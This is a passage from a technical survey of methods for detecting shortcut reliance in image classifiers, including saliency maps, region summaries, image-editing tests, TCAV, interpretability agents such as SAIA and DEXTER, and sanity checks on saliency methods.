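The mean also depends on how concentrated the saliency is. Suppose a cactus covers 8,000 pixels with a total saliency of 80, and the bird's eye covers 40 pixels with a total of 4. The cactus has twenty times as much saliency, but its mean is 0.01 and the eye's is 0.1, so the eye ranks higher. SATs also record each region's total saliency and size, so users who suspect that the classifier relies on a large background feature can check those columns.

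To summarise a class, the software averages the rows with the same name. It can do this in two ways, which differ in how they treat uncommon features. Suppose 20 of 100 photographs contain a cactus with a mean saliency of 0.5, and all 100 show a wing with a mean of 0.2. The relative average counts only the photographs where the region occurs, which gives 0.5 for the cactus and 0.2 for the wing. The absolute average counts missing regions as zero, which lowers the cactus to 0.1 and puts it below the wing. The relative average is therefore better for finding an occasional shortcut, and the absolute average for judging how much a feature matters across the class.

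Hinns and Martens first applied SATs to a dataset of human actions. In the training images, the action can be predicted from the surroundings, with climbers on rock walls and divers underwater. They compared a network trained on these images with one also trained on images of actions in other surroundings. In the second network, the person generally mattered more and the rock and water mattered less, as one would hope. But the person came first in only one of the six rankings they show, which cover three classes for each network. The second network's training also included cropped and flipped images, so the wider range of surroundings may not explain the whole difference.

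A second experiment used horses and zebras from ImageNet. The researchers put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra photos and trained networks with different shares of watermarked zebras. The watermark stood out in the SATs once 15% of the zebras had it. Yet even at 25%, accuracy on clean and watermarked test images differed by only 3.6 percentage points. With the strongest shortcut, the gap reached 50 points because the network classified every watermarked image as a zebra and every clean one as a horse.

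This shows that saliency can reveal a partly learned shortcut before accuracy suffers much. It is weaker evidence that SATs find rare or unsuspected shortcuts, since every test image that the researchers summarised had a watermark. They also included "watermark" in the list of twelve names they gave the segmentation software, and without that name the watermark would have had no row of its own. For ordinary ImageNet classes, they asked ChatGPT to suggest twelve parts typical of each class and then edited the suggestions. Such a list will include a zebra's mane and hooves but is unlikely to include a copyright tag. The software can also choose its own regions, which avoids this problem but gives users less control over the level of detail.

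### Comparing the map with a marked region

Often a user only wants to know whether the model looks at the bird at all. For this, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, compare two sets of pixels in each image: the region $G$ that a person has marked as the object, and the region $H$ that the saliency map highlights. Most maps assign every pixel a value, so the user has to set a threshold first, for example one standard deviation above the mean. Three scores, each between 0 and 1, describe the overlap:

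$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|G\cap H|}{|G\cup H|}, \qquad \mathrm{GTC} = \frac{|G\cap H|}{|G|}, \qquad \mathrm{SC} = \frac{|G\cap H|}{|H|}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how similar the highlighted region is to the region the object covers. Ground truth coverage (GTC) is the share of the object that the map highlights, and saliency coverage (SC) is the share of the highlighted pixels that lie on the object. If the bird covers 1,000 pixels and the map highlights 200 of them along with 1,800 pixels of cactus, GTC is 0.20, SC is 0.10 and IoU is $200/2{,}800 \approx 0.07$.

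Boggust and colleagues distinguish eight patterns by combining the overlap with whether the prediction was correct.

| Overlap | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The regions nearly match (high IoU) | Human aligned | Confuser |
| The map covers part of the object and little else (high SC, low GTC) | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| The map covers the object and its surroundings (high GTC, low SC) | Context dependent | Context confusion |
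| The map covers mainly the surroundings (all scores low) | Sufficient context | Distractor |

Their examples from ImageNet include an electric locomotive that the model recognised mainly from the tracks ("sufficient context") and a wrong prediction of "arctic fox" based on snow ("distractor"). A gila woodpecker recognised by its cactus would also count as "sufficient context". However, the scores do not fully support these names, because a low overlap means only that the map highlighted the surroundings. Only a test with the bird removed could establish that the surroundings were sufficient.

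Shared Interest is well suited to finding shortcuts behind correct predictions, which the practitioners in the bird study tended to overlook. A user can sort all correctly classified gila woodpeckers by SC and open those with the lowest scores first. If the model relies on the cactus in some images, those images should come first. A dermatologist tried the method on a model for recognising skin cancer, and a machine learning researcher tried it on beer reviews. Both found it faster and more systematic than their earlier browsing, but this is only a demonstration because each task had one user.

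The method can also work in reverse. The user marks any region of a photograph, such as the cactus, and the software looks for the class whose saliency map matches it best. If the best match were "gila woodpecker", the user could test the hypothesis that the classifier uses cacti to recognise that bird.

These scores do not detect faulty features on the object itself. If a model recognises pine grosbeaks by their red plumage, its saliency maps highlight the bird, so its correct predictions appear as "human aligned" or "sufficient subset", although it will fail on the yellow females. The marked region may also be inaccurate. The ImageNet examples used rectangular boxes, and a box around a bird on a cactus usually includes some cactus.

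### Labour, rare patterns and features without a location

The methods require different kinds of human work. For SECA, a crowd worker took 28 minutes on average to process ten images, and three workers handled each image. A list based on 300 images therefore takes about 42 hours of paid work, and a new model needs new maps and new names. Shared Interest requires a marked object in every image, but the marks remain valid when the model changes. SATs need only a list of names and some checking of the software's outlines. SpRAy requires no annotation in advance, but Delzer and Bender's experience suggests that it moves the work to tuning and interpretation, which take more expertise than naming objects.

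| Method | A pattern in few images | A feature without a location, such as a colour cast |
|---|---|---|
| SpRAy | Visible if the maps are alike and form their own cluster | Possible with scores from deeper layers, but unreliable |
| SECA | Easily missing from the sample | Only if workers name it as an attribute |
| SATs | Visible in the relative average if the region has a name | No region to measure |
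| Shared Interest | Visible when the user sorts the images | Looks like reliance on object and background together |

SECA has the clearest problem with rare patterns, because workers see only a sample. A sample of 300 images divided equally among ten species has only 30 of each, and could miss an uncommon pattern altogether. The other methods can process every image in the class with little extra work, but someone still has to recognise the pattern in the output, and a cluster of six genuine cases and 24 false ones is easy to misread.

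Features without a location are difficult for all four methods. In the tissue images, each hospital's colour cast covers the whole picture, so no region of a map corresponds to it. SpRAy came closest to finding it. In the class where both hospitals were equally common, 71% of its labels were correct for one hospital and 65% for the other, compared with about 50% for guessing. The size of a follicle is also hard to identify, because a map may highlight the follicle whether the model uses its size or its layers of cells. To find out whether the model uses colour or size, a user has to change that feature and see how the model responds.

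## Testing the hypothesis with edited images and chosen concepts

The hypothesis that a cactus in the image causes the model to predict gila woodpecker cannot be settled with a saliency map, which only shows where the model was sensitive in an existing photograph. Testing it requires photographs without the cactus. Photographs of woodpeckers at garden feeders help, but they also differ from the cactus photographs in pose, light and distance, whereas an edited copy of a cactus photograph ideally differs only in the cactus.

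### Removing the cactus

Let $x$ be a photograph of a gila woodpecker on a cactus and $x^-$ the same photograph with the cactus painted over. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure the effect of such a removal as the drop in the raw class score:

$$\Delta(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(x^-).$$

Suppose the "gila woodpecker" score falls from 9 to 4, while the second-highest score, for the hairy woodpecker, stays at 3. The model still predicts "gila woodpecker", but Wang and Lu count a large enough drop as reliance whether or not the prediction changes. They discard pairs in which the edit failed, altered much of the rest of the picture or left conspicuous traces.

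A test that counts only changed answers can miss a shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in small photographs with eight planted shortcuts, such as a colour tint and a border. Altering one shortcut rarely changed an answer, because the others outweighed it. So in three of five training runs, a test that counted changed answers found none of the eight. A test that measured changes in the score margin found them all.

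It also matters that the edit takes place in the image and not deep inside the network. Wang and Lu ran each network on the original and on the edited photograph. They then replaced the internal values at the feature's position in one layer with those from the edited run. If $S_c^{(l)}$ is the score after a replacement in layer $l$, the share of the removal effect that it reproduces is

$$W_l = \frac{S_c(x) - S_c^{(l)}}{S_c(x) - S_c(x^-)}.$$

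In the example, a replacement in an early layer might lower the score from 9 to 4.5, so $W_l = 0.9$, while one in a late layer might lower it only to 8, so $W_l = 0.2$. Wang and Lu found this pattern across datasets and network designs. The feature's trace first spread beyond its original position, and in later layers, replacing the values at that position no longer undid the feature's effect. A coarse map from a late layer, such as Grad-CAM's, may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen without the cactus.

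### Adding a cactus to other birds

A user can also edit an image to show a goldfinch on a cactus, which the made-up test set lacks. Users need to test both removal and insertion, as illustrated by the models in the discussion of single maps, for which cactus and wing had equal Shapley values.

| How the model uses cactus and woodpecker wing | Score when the cactus disappears from a woodpecker photograph | Score when a cactus appears in a goldfinch photograph |
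|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | stays at 1 | rises from 0 to 1 |
| Each adds half a point | falls from 1 to 0.5 | rises from 0 to 0.5 |
| Both are necessary | falls from 1 to 0 | stays at 0 |

The model in the top row calls any bird on a cactus a gila woodpecker, but a user who only removed cacti would miss this error. The model in the bottom row never recognises a gila woodpecker away from a cactus, which a user who only added cacti would miss.

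### The spurious score

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned the insertion test into a number, the spurious score. They take images that lack the feature and that the model does not assign to class $c$, add the feature to each, and count how many switch:

$$\text{spurious score} = \frac{\text{number of these images that the model assigns to } c \text{ after the edit}}{\text{number of these images}}.$$

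In the made-up test set of 1,000 birds, the model classifies 60 photographs as gila woodpeckers, and the other 940 show no cactus. Suppose a user pastes a cactus into each of the 940 and the model then classifies 846 of them as gila woodpeckers. The spurious score is $846/940 = 0.90$. If only 47 switched, it would be 0.05.

Adebayo and colleagues used the score to certify models before testing explanations on them. They call a model "spurious" if it scores above 0.85 and "normal" if it scores below 0.1 for every class and every planted signal. These cut-offs suit an experiment that needs clear cases, but in practice a model that scores 0.4 has a serious fault and fits neither label.

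A low score doesn't rule out reliance on a spurious feature either. The 940 photographs include 40 gila woodpeckers without a cactus. The model that needs both the bird and the cactus classifies these 40 correctly once a cactus is added, but none of the 900 other birds switch to the gila woodpecker class. Its spurious score is therefore $40/940 \approx 0.04$, although it misclassifies 40% of the gila woodpeckers. It helps to report the target species separately, and to compute the share of photographs assigned to the class that leave it when the cactus is removed, which for this model is all 60.

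Editing a random sample of the 940 photographs is enough to get a usable answer. If all 20 photographs in a sample switch, the 95% lower bound on the score is $0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86$.

### Edits that change the answer by themselves

A badly pasted cactus adds hard edges and the wrong lighting to an image. These can change the score, just as the grey square in an occlusion test can, so a change in score after an edit is not by itself evidence about the effect of the cactus.

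Alavi's results show that edit tests, like medical trials, need placebos. Alavi's software proposed features that a model might rely on, changed each one in a set of images, and compared the effect on the score with that of harmless pixel changes. By this standard, it also confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, which were edits of the same kind that left the suspected feature in place, such as swapping one background for another of the same type. The test images had unusually high or low margins, and any large edit changed those margins. When Alavi compared each edit with placebos instead, the false confirmations fell to zero, and the software still confirmed all the hypotheses from its first round. Alavi made this change after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested again.

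For the woodpecker, a suitable placebo is repainting the cactus as a different cactus. If repainting it as a dead tree lowers the score by 5 points on average, and repainting it as another cactus lowers the score by 1, then losing the cactus accounts for about 4 of the 5 points.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by assembling their images from parts. In the Waterbirds dataset, which Wang and Lu and Alavi both use, every picture is a bird cut out of one photograph and pasted onto a land or water scene. Swapping the scene produces an image no more unusual than the model's training images. Researchers don't have this advantage when they test a model trained on ordinary photographs.

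### Generated counterfactual images

Image generators may produce more natural edits. An edited version of a photograph is often called a counterfactual image. Some programs let the user name the feature to change, which is useful for testing an existing hypothesis. Others alter the image until the model's prediction changes, as the teacher-based correction method did in the comparison with SpRAy. A person then has to work out what the program changed, so these images are more useful for suggesting a hypothesis than for testing one.

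To edit images from written instructions, Alavi used one model to find the region named in the instruction, another to repaint it, and a third, which handles both images and text, to check the result. The edits damaged the main object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14 to 43% of the edits that passed the check really changed the background. Such failures make a shortcut's effect on the score look smaller than it is. If removing the cactus would lower the score by 5 but only 30% of the edits remove it, the average measured drop is 1.5.

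Other generators change too much of the image. If an editor removes the cactus and also turns the desert into a lawn, we can't tell which change lowered the score. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) compares two programs, Detect and Mimicry, that alter images until the classifier's answer changes. In the paper's example pairs, Detect mostly changes a small area and a single attribute, while Mimicry often alters several features at once.

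Checking a random sample of the edits guards against both faults. In one of Alavi's experiments, some edits replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label. An audit of 50 such edits found all of them bad, and the procedure discarded that type. For the two legitimate types, the upper bound on the share of bad edits was 5.8%, which is what the formula for random maps gives when none of 50 is bad: $1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$.

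### Testing a concept inside the network

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which uses example images of a concept instead of edited photographs. The user collects a set of images that show the concept, such as cacti, and a set of random images. The user then runs both sets through the network and records each image's activations in one layer as a long list of numbers. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the concept images from those of the random images. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the concept activation vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards the concept images.

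Imagine a layer with only two neurons. The cactus photographs have average activations of $(4, 5)$ and the random ones $(1, 1)$, with the same round spread in both groups. The vector then points along the difference, $(3, 4)$. Scaled to length 1, it is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$.

The next step takes a photograph $x$ of the class and measures how the class score would change if its activations $a(x)$ moved slightly in this direction:

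$$D(x) = \nabla_a S_c\big(a(x)\big) \cdot v.$$

If the derivatives of the "gila woodpecker" score for the two neurons are $(2, 1)$, then $D = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$, so a small step towards "cactus" raises the score. If the derivatives are $(1, -2)$, then $D = 1 \times 0.6 - 2 \times 0.8 = -1$, and the same step lowers the score.

The usual class-level score, the TCAV score, is the share of the class's images for which $D(x)$ is positive. If nine of ten woodpecker photographs have $D = 2$ and one has $D = -1$, the score is 0.9. It would also be 0.9 if the nine positive values were only 0.01. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on attacking concept-based tools, therefore uses a variant that averages the values of $D$, which gives $(9 \times 2 - 1)/10 = 1.7$ in the first example.

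A high score from one vector means little. Photographs of one class tend to have similar derivatives, so even a meaningless direction can raise the score for nearly all of them. The remedy is to train vectors on random images in place of the cactus images, compute their scores, and compare the two groups with a t-test. Suppose ten cactus vectors, each trained against a fresh random set, have an average score of 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and ten random vectors have 0.52 and 0.20. Then

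$$t = \frac{0.90 - 0.52}{\sqrt{0.05^2/10 + 0.20^2/10}} \approx 5.8,$$

which would be very unlikely (p below 0.001) if cactus images were no different from random ones.

TCAV does not need to tie a concept to a region of the image, so it can in principle test features that saliency maps cannot locate. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a concept may be spread over the whole picture. However, the concept vector captures whatever the concept images share. Photographs of cacti also contain sand and bright sky, so a significant score for "cactus" may be a score for "desert". Comparing cacti with desert scenes without cacti, instead of with random images, reduces this risk. Like gradient maps, TCAV can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. It also relies on small changes to values inside the network, which may move them towards values that no photograph would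 produce, so an edited image is more direct evidence.

The user must supply the concept images, and so must already suspect the cactus. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays with planted signals, such as a hospital tag. When they supplied the tag as a concept, TCAV showed that the network relied on it. When they supplied only clinical concepts, they could not distinguish that network's scores from those of a normal one. TCAV failed to detect a blurred background even when they tested for it explicitly, which makes it less likely that TCAV can handle features without a location.

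### A program that runs the experiments

Editing images and collecting concepts takes time, and several groups have built software that does both. MAIA, a 2024 system, lets a language model write small programs that generate images, edit them and query a vision model, but it stops at its initial conclusion. SAIA, which Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) present in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, adds a stage that tests the conclusion.

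SAIA receives a classifier and a target, such as "teddy bear". It can retrieve the 15 ImageNet photographs with the highest scores for the target, generate new images from text, edit images, and use another model to describe what a group of images has in common. Its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lists hypotheses, writes an experiment as code, reads the resulting scores and updates the list. It repeats this until it reaches a description, for example that the classifier gives higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings.

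A separate copy of the language model then writes 20 image descriptions, all with a teddy bear. Ten include the educational setting and should score high, and the other ten leave it out and should score low. An image generator produces the pictures, and the classifier scores them. If the two groups' average scores are too close, the results go back to SAIA for another round. In this example, pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, whatever the setting, so the next hypothesis was about children. A run can last up to ten rounds, which cost about $3 in total, but most runs end after two to four.

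Li and colleagues built 130 models with 18 types of planted reliance, so they knew for certain what each model relied on. One example is a bird detector that gives birds higher scores when they are on a beach. Each model combines two existing networks, one that detects the object and one that checks for the attribute, and reduces the object's score if the attribute is missing. This makes the task easier than usual because every planted attribute has a simple name, whereas a trained network may rely on scattered pixels that nobody can name.

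Li and colleagues' main measure, the predictiveness score, is the share of 20 new images for which the description correctly predicts a high or low score. If nine of the ten "high" images and eight of the ten "low" ones behave as predicted, predictiveness is $17/20 = 0.85$. SAIA's average rose over the rounds and ended above that of a MAIA-style agent. Some of this gain is to be expected, because SAIA revises its description until it does well on a similar check of its own. However, SAIA still did better when Li and colleagues ran ten MAIA-style agents and kept the description with the best predictiveness score.

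They also had GPT-4 judge which of two descriptions was closer to the truth. When the planted reliance was strong, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's description to those of three competing methods in 59 to 62% of comparisons. Chance would give 50%, so the advantage is real but modest. Neither measure gives the share of descriptions that are correct.

Ten further models each had two planted attributes. Five required both, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach. SAIA named both attributes for four of these models, and the MAIA-style agent did so for none. The other five accepted either attribute, and SAIA named both for only one of them and neither for three. For the model that accepted benches that were either wooden or on a beach, it answered "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Li and colleagues suspect that SAIA stops searching once it has found one attribute. The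 rates are rough because each group had only five models, but the either-or models, which were harder for SAIA, have the same structure as the model that accepts either a cactus or a wing, which also produced a blank occlusion map.

Li and colleagues then applied SAIA to two widely used models: CLIP, which matches images with text, and YOLOv8, which detects objects. Because SAIA had worked largely with generated images, they checked its descriptions on real photographs with and without the attribute described.

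| Target and attribute | Average score on generated images, with and without the attribute | Average score on real images, with and without the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP: teacher, in a classroom | 0.22 and 0.17 | 0.25 and 0.23 |
| CLIP: scientist, in a traditional laboratory | 0.22 and 0.16 | 0.21 and 0.17 |
| YOLOv8: pedestrian, at a crosswalk | 0.54 and 0.33 | 0.49 and 0.07 |
| YOLOv8: biker, seen at an angle or from behind | 0.35 and 0.32 | 0.18 and 0.03 |

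The direction was the same every time, but the gap shrank from 0.05 to 0.02 for teachers and from 0.06 to 0.01 for wine glasses (not shown here). Without a measure of spread, gaps this small are hard to distinguish from chance. The large gap for pedestrians is more convincing, although real photographs without a crosswalk may also show people who are smaller or further away.

### Starting from the model

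SAIA begins with photographs that score high. Without using any photographs, *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words that make an image generator produce pictures the classifier assigns to a chosen class.

DEXTER starts with a sentence with gaps. A language model fills the gaps, Stable Diffusion turns the sentence into an image, and the classifier returns a probability for the class. Because every step is differentiable, DEXTER can trace the probability back to a small set of adjustable numbers that steer the choice of words, and change those numbers to raise the probability. This takes about ten minutes per class. To write a report on the class, DEXTER then generates 50 images that the classifier scores highly for the class. One language model captions the images, and another summarises the captions.

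Carnemolla and colleagues tested the search on 30 ImageNet classes, 15 labelled with spurious features and 15 with features of the object. For each class they generated 100 images and counted how many activated it.

| Prompt for the image generator | Classes with spurious features | Classes with object features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43 | 86 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41 | 79 |
| DEXTER | 63 | 88 |

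DEXTER helped most where the classifier relies on something outside the object, as expected if its words capture the surroundings. But results varied widely between classes, and if the two groups of 15 were independent, the gain of 20 images would be only about 1.5 standard errors.

Repairing models gives better evidence that the words identify shortcuts. Carnemolla and colleagues used DEXTER's words to sort a dataset's images into groups, then retrained the classifier to do well on every group. On CelebA, a collection of faces in which few of the blond people are men, accuracy on the worst group was 91.3%, compared with 47.7% after ordinary training. On Waterbirds it was 90.5%, compared with 62.6%. The best competing methods, which took their words from the data, reached 90.4% on CelebA and 92.4% on Waterbirds.

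The evidence for the written reports is weaker. Participants rated reports on age-estimating classifiers, some trained on data with a gender imbalance, an average of 4.0 out of 5. Participants already knew about the imbalance, so they were judging whether a report matched a known fault.

DEXTER has to calculate derivatives through the classifier, which is impossible when a company offers its model only as an online service. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, replace the derivatives with written feedback, so the method needs only the output probabilities. The software compares the probability $s_t$ for the current image with a running average $\bar{s}_{t-1}$ of earlier ones, and with a target $\tau$:

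$$T_t = s_t - \bar{s}_{t-1}, \qquad I_t = \max(0,\ \tau - s_t).$$

Suppose the running average is 0.30, the new image scores 0.45 and the target is 0.90. Then $T_t$ is 0.15, so the prompt is improving, and $I_t$ is 0.45, which is the remaining gap to the target. The software translates both numbers into short instructions. One language model uses these to criticise the prompt, and a second rewrites it in at most 20 words. The software keeps a record of the best prompts so that good words aren't lost, and the highest-scoring words become the description of the class. Carnemolla and colleagues report that UNBOX is competitive with methods that can access the network's internals.

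### Where the language model's expectations enter

Gila woodpeckers nest in cacti and hooded mergansers live on water, so a language model that has read about birds could guess from the species names, without running the classifier, that it relies on cacti and water to recognise them. That guess would be correct for Balayn and colleagues' model, but the language model would make it with equal confidence for a classifier that recognises the birds by their plumage.

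Li and colleagues tested for this using models with reversed stereotypes, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when the wearer is a man. SAIA's descriptions of these models improved over the rounds but were less predictive than its descriptions of models with the usual stereotypes. The researchers attributed the difference to expectations in the language model, which may limit the hypotheses it considers and lead to confirmation bias. Image generators also introduce bias. When prompted for "a person wearing a tie", the generator almost always drew a man, so "person" and "man" produced nearly the same test.

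A prompt can also give away the answer. SAIA's prompt tells it to look for context and demographic biases, which are among the main groups in the benchmark. *AnyBottle* (2026), which uses MAIA to name the concepts that neurons respond to, has to tell the language model that the dogs, cats and grass in its instructions are only examples and not evidence. Alavi's software filters out any hypothesis about the object itself, so it can suggest the cactus but never the red plumage of the pine grosbeak. Even for backgrounds and other context, by a keyword check set before the experiment, it identified the right shortcut on four of five datasets under a lenient rule and two of five under a strict one.

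A benchmark may not reveal that an agent is guessing. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an agent tested on whether it reproduces an earlier analysis may have memorised that analysis or picked up superficial cues. A simple control is to give the language model only the class name and see whether it proposes the same feature.

UNBOX assumes no access to the class definitions, so its search cannot start from the word "woodpecker". But once the search reaches that word, the image generator may add a cactus that the prompt didn't mention, and "cactus" could end up in the description of a classifier that uses only the bird. Adding a cactus to photographs of goldfinches would show whether the classifier responds to cacti.

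## What saliency maps show about overfitting

Some practitioners Balayn and colleagues interviewed used saliency maps to detect overfitting, and one read very small bright areas as a sign of it. Whether a map can show overfitting may depend on whether the practitioners used the word to mean memorisation or reliance on a shortcut.

### Networks that memorised random labels

Researchers can force a network to memorise by shuffling the labels of its training images, so that a picture of a seven may be labelled "two". The pictures then contain nothing that predicts their labels. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, points out that a network can get such labels right only by memorising them, and that even fairly small networks can do this for a large dataset.

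In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency methods by training small networks on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing, once with the true labels and once with shuffled ones. The networks trained on shuffled labels matched those labels on more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on test images. The researchers then compared the two networks' maps of the same test images. If a map reflects what a network has learned, the two maps of an image should look very different.

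| Method | Map after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|
| Input gradient and SmoothGrad | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed, with more disconnected bright areas |
| Guided backpropagation | Changed visibly, but still highlighted most of the digit |
| Gradient times input, and integrated gradients | Many signs changed, but the digit was still clearly visible |

Guided backpropagation computes an input gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back through the network. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value, which explains why the digit stays visible. Suppose two black background pixels and two pixels of the digit have the values $(0, 0, 1, 0.8)$. With invented derivatives, the normal network's map might be

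$$(0,\,0,\,1,\,0.8)\odot(0.5,\,-0.2,\,0.9,\,0.3) = (0,\,0,\,0.9,\,0.24),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. If the memorising network's derivatives are $(-0.7, 0.4, -0.2, 0.6)$, its map is $(0, 0, -0.2, 0.48)$. Both maps are blank on the background and outline the digit, whatever the networks have learned. Integrated gradients with a black baseline has the same property. Software that displays only absolute values also hides the changes of sign.

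*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes the saliency maps of a handwritten zero from a memorising network and a sound one as very similar for most of the methods. An analyst using those methods could easily mistake the memorising network's map for the sound network's.

The methods whose maps did change may not be useful for detecting memorisation either. Adebayo and colleagues could see the change because they had both networks, but a practitioner has only one. Their test shows that a map depends on the training labels, but it doesn't show that memorisation has a recognisable look. Some of the change may also be unrelated to memorisation, since retraining alone can change a network's maps. The more disconnected Grad-CAM areas are the closest thing to a visible sign of memorisation, but they come from small networks trained on entirely random labels. The researchers measured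 how similar the maps were but didn't measure the size of their bright areas, so the belief about tiny maps remains untested.

Test accuracy immediately reveals this kind of memorisation, because the networks scored over 95% on the training images but only about 10% on new images from ten classes. Partial memorisation is harder to see, but researchers can measure it without a saliency map. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds outputs to a network that learn to predict random labels during normal training. The more accurate these outputs become, the greater the network's capacity to memorise.

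### Networks with random weights

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. They compared each new map with the original by rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

The input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. For an X-ray of a hand, the guided backpropagation maps from a trained network and a fully random one were virtually indistinguishable. With integrated gradients, a bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers.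 The rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation fell to about zero almost immediately if they kept the signs of the map values, but stayed high if they used absolute values.

Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. They use the simplest case, a single layer with one small filter, to show why a network can behave like an edge detector. In this case, the derivative for a pixel depends only on which of the filter's positions around it are active. The pattern of active positions is the same throughout a uniform area, so the map is flat there. The pattern changes at an edge, which makes the edge stand out even when the weights are random.

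A network that has learned nothing about birds could produce a saliency map showing the outline of a woodpecker, so the outline doesn't prove that the network recognises the bird.

### What the checks can establish

Later researchers agree that a map should depend on the model but dispute what the checks show about individual methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the images used in the checks made guided backpropagation look worse than it is. If an image contains only a digit, the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the map for a random network may highlight it too, so the two maps can match even if the method is sound.

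To test this, Yona and Greenfeld built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. In one task, an image might show an espresso next to a baboon, with "espresso" as the correct label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for a network with random weights but only the espresso for the trained network. This result is encouraging for photographs that contain both a woodpecker and a cactus. However, it comes from a few designed tasks and example maps that the researchers judged by eye, and they tested only random weights, not random labels.

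Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* *Explanations*, object that noisy maps have an unfair advantage. A common similarity measure, SSIM, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. For two maps of pure noise, the covariance is about zero. With variances of 0.05 and $C = 0.001$, the factor is only $0.001/0.101 \approx 0.01$. A method that drew random dots would therefore pass the check with an excellent score, although its maps would explain nothing.

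Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot use it, so a faithful map has to stay dark there both before and after randomisation. In their own comparison, guided backpropagation did badly when they randomised weights, but it did clearly better than input gradients and integrated gradients when they covered parts of the image and recorded how the output changed.

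Results also vary between networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review, lists SmoothGrad as passing both checks but warns that the outcome depends on the implementation, network and dataset. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop diseases, SmoothGrad maps still had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the researchers randomised the classifier layer, and 0.81 after they also randomised the last feature block. Grad-CAM's correlations were 0.39 and 0.37. This matters for the practitioners in the bird study, who relied on SmoothGrad, although the crop result comes from one network and 40 images.

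It is sensible to run the checks on the network and images in question. If a method produces nearly the same map from random weights, the user should not treat that map as evidence of what the network learned. If the map changes, it may still be wrong. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) takes this approach and uses weight randomisation only as a complement to other tests.

### Crosses, boxes and X-rays

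A network that relies on a shortcut has learned a real pattern in its training data, so its saliency map might at least show that shortcut. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They assumed at the start that a network that works on new data should rely on the features an expert would use.

The simplest images contained one or two crosses, and the network had to classify them by number. In the training images, a small box was always in the bottom left corner for one cross and the bottom right for two, so the network could get the answer from the box alone. The researchers swapped the sides in the test images.

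The performance measure was AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the network scores every negative image above every positive one. The ordinary network relied on the box and had an AUC of 0.

The researchers then tried to make networks ignore everything outside a marked region, such as the crosses. Two of their methods add a penalty to the usual training error $L$:

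$$L_{\text{GradMask}} = L + \lambda\left\lVert \frac{\partial |S_0-S_1|}{\partial x}\odot(1-m)\right\rVert_2, \qquad L_{\text{ActDiff}} = L + \lambda\lVert o(x_m)-o(x)\rVert_2.$$

Here $m$ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. GradMask penalises any effect that pixels outside the region have on the difference between the two class scores. ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal values $o$ for the full image $x$ and for a copy $x_m$ with the outside pixels shuffled. A third method, Masked, trains the network on the shuffled copies. The researchers also tried RRR, another gradient penalty, and an adversarial method, in which a second network is trained to distinguish full images from shuffled ones using the first network's internal values.

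On the crosses task, networks whose maps moved from the box to the crosses generally did better on the test images. But even here, the Masked networks solved the task while their maps still highlighted the box.

### Better maps without a better network

Viviano and colleagues then used chest X-rays. In one task, networks had to detect an enlarged heart in images collected at two sites. In the training set, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one site, and in the test set 90% came from the other. In another task, networks had to detect pneumonia, which the researchers tied to the direction of the X-ray beam in the same way. The marked region was a central circle for the heart and an expert's box around the affected area for pneumonia.

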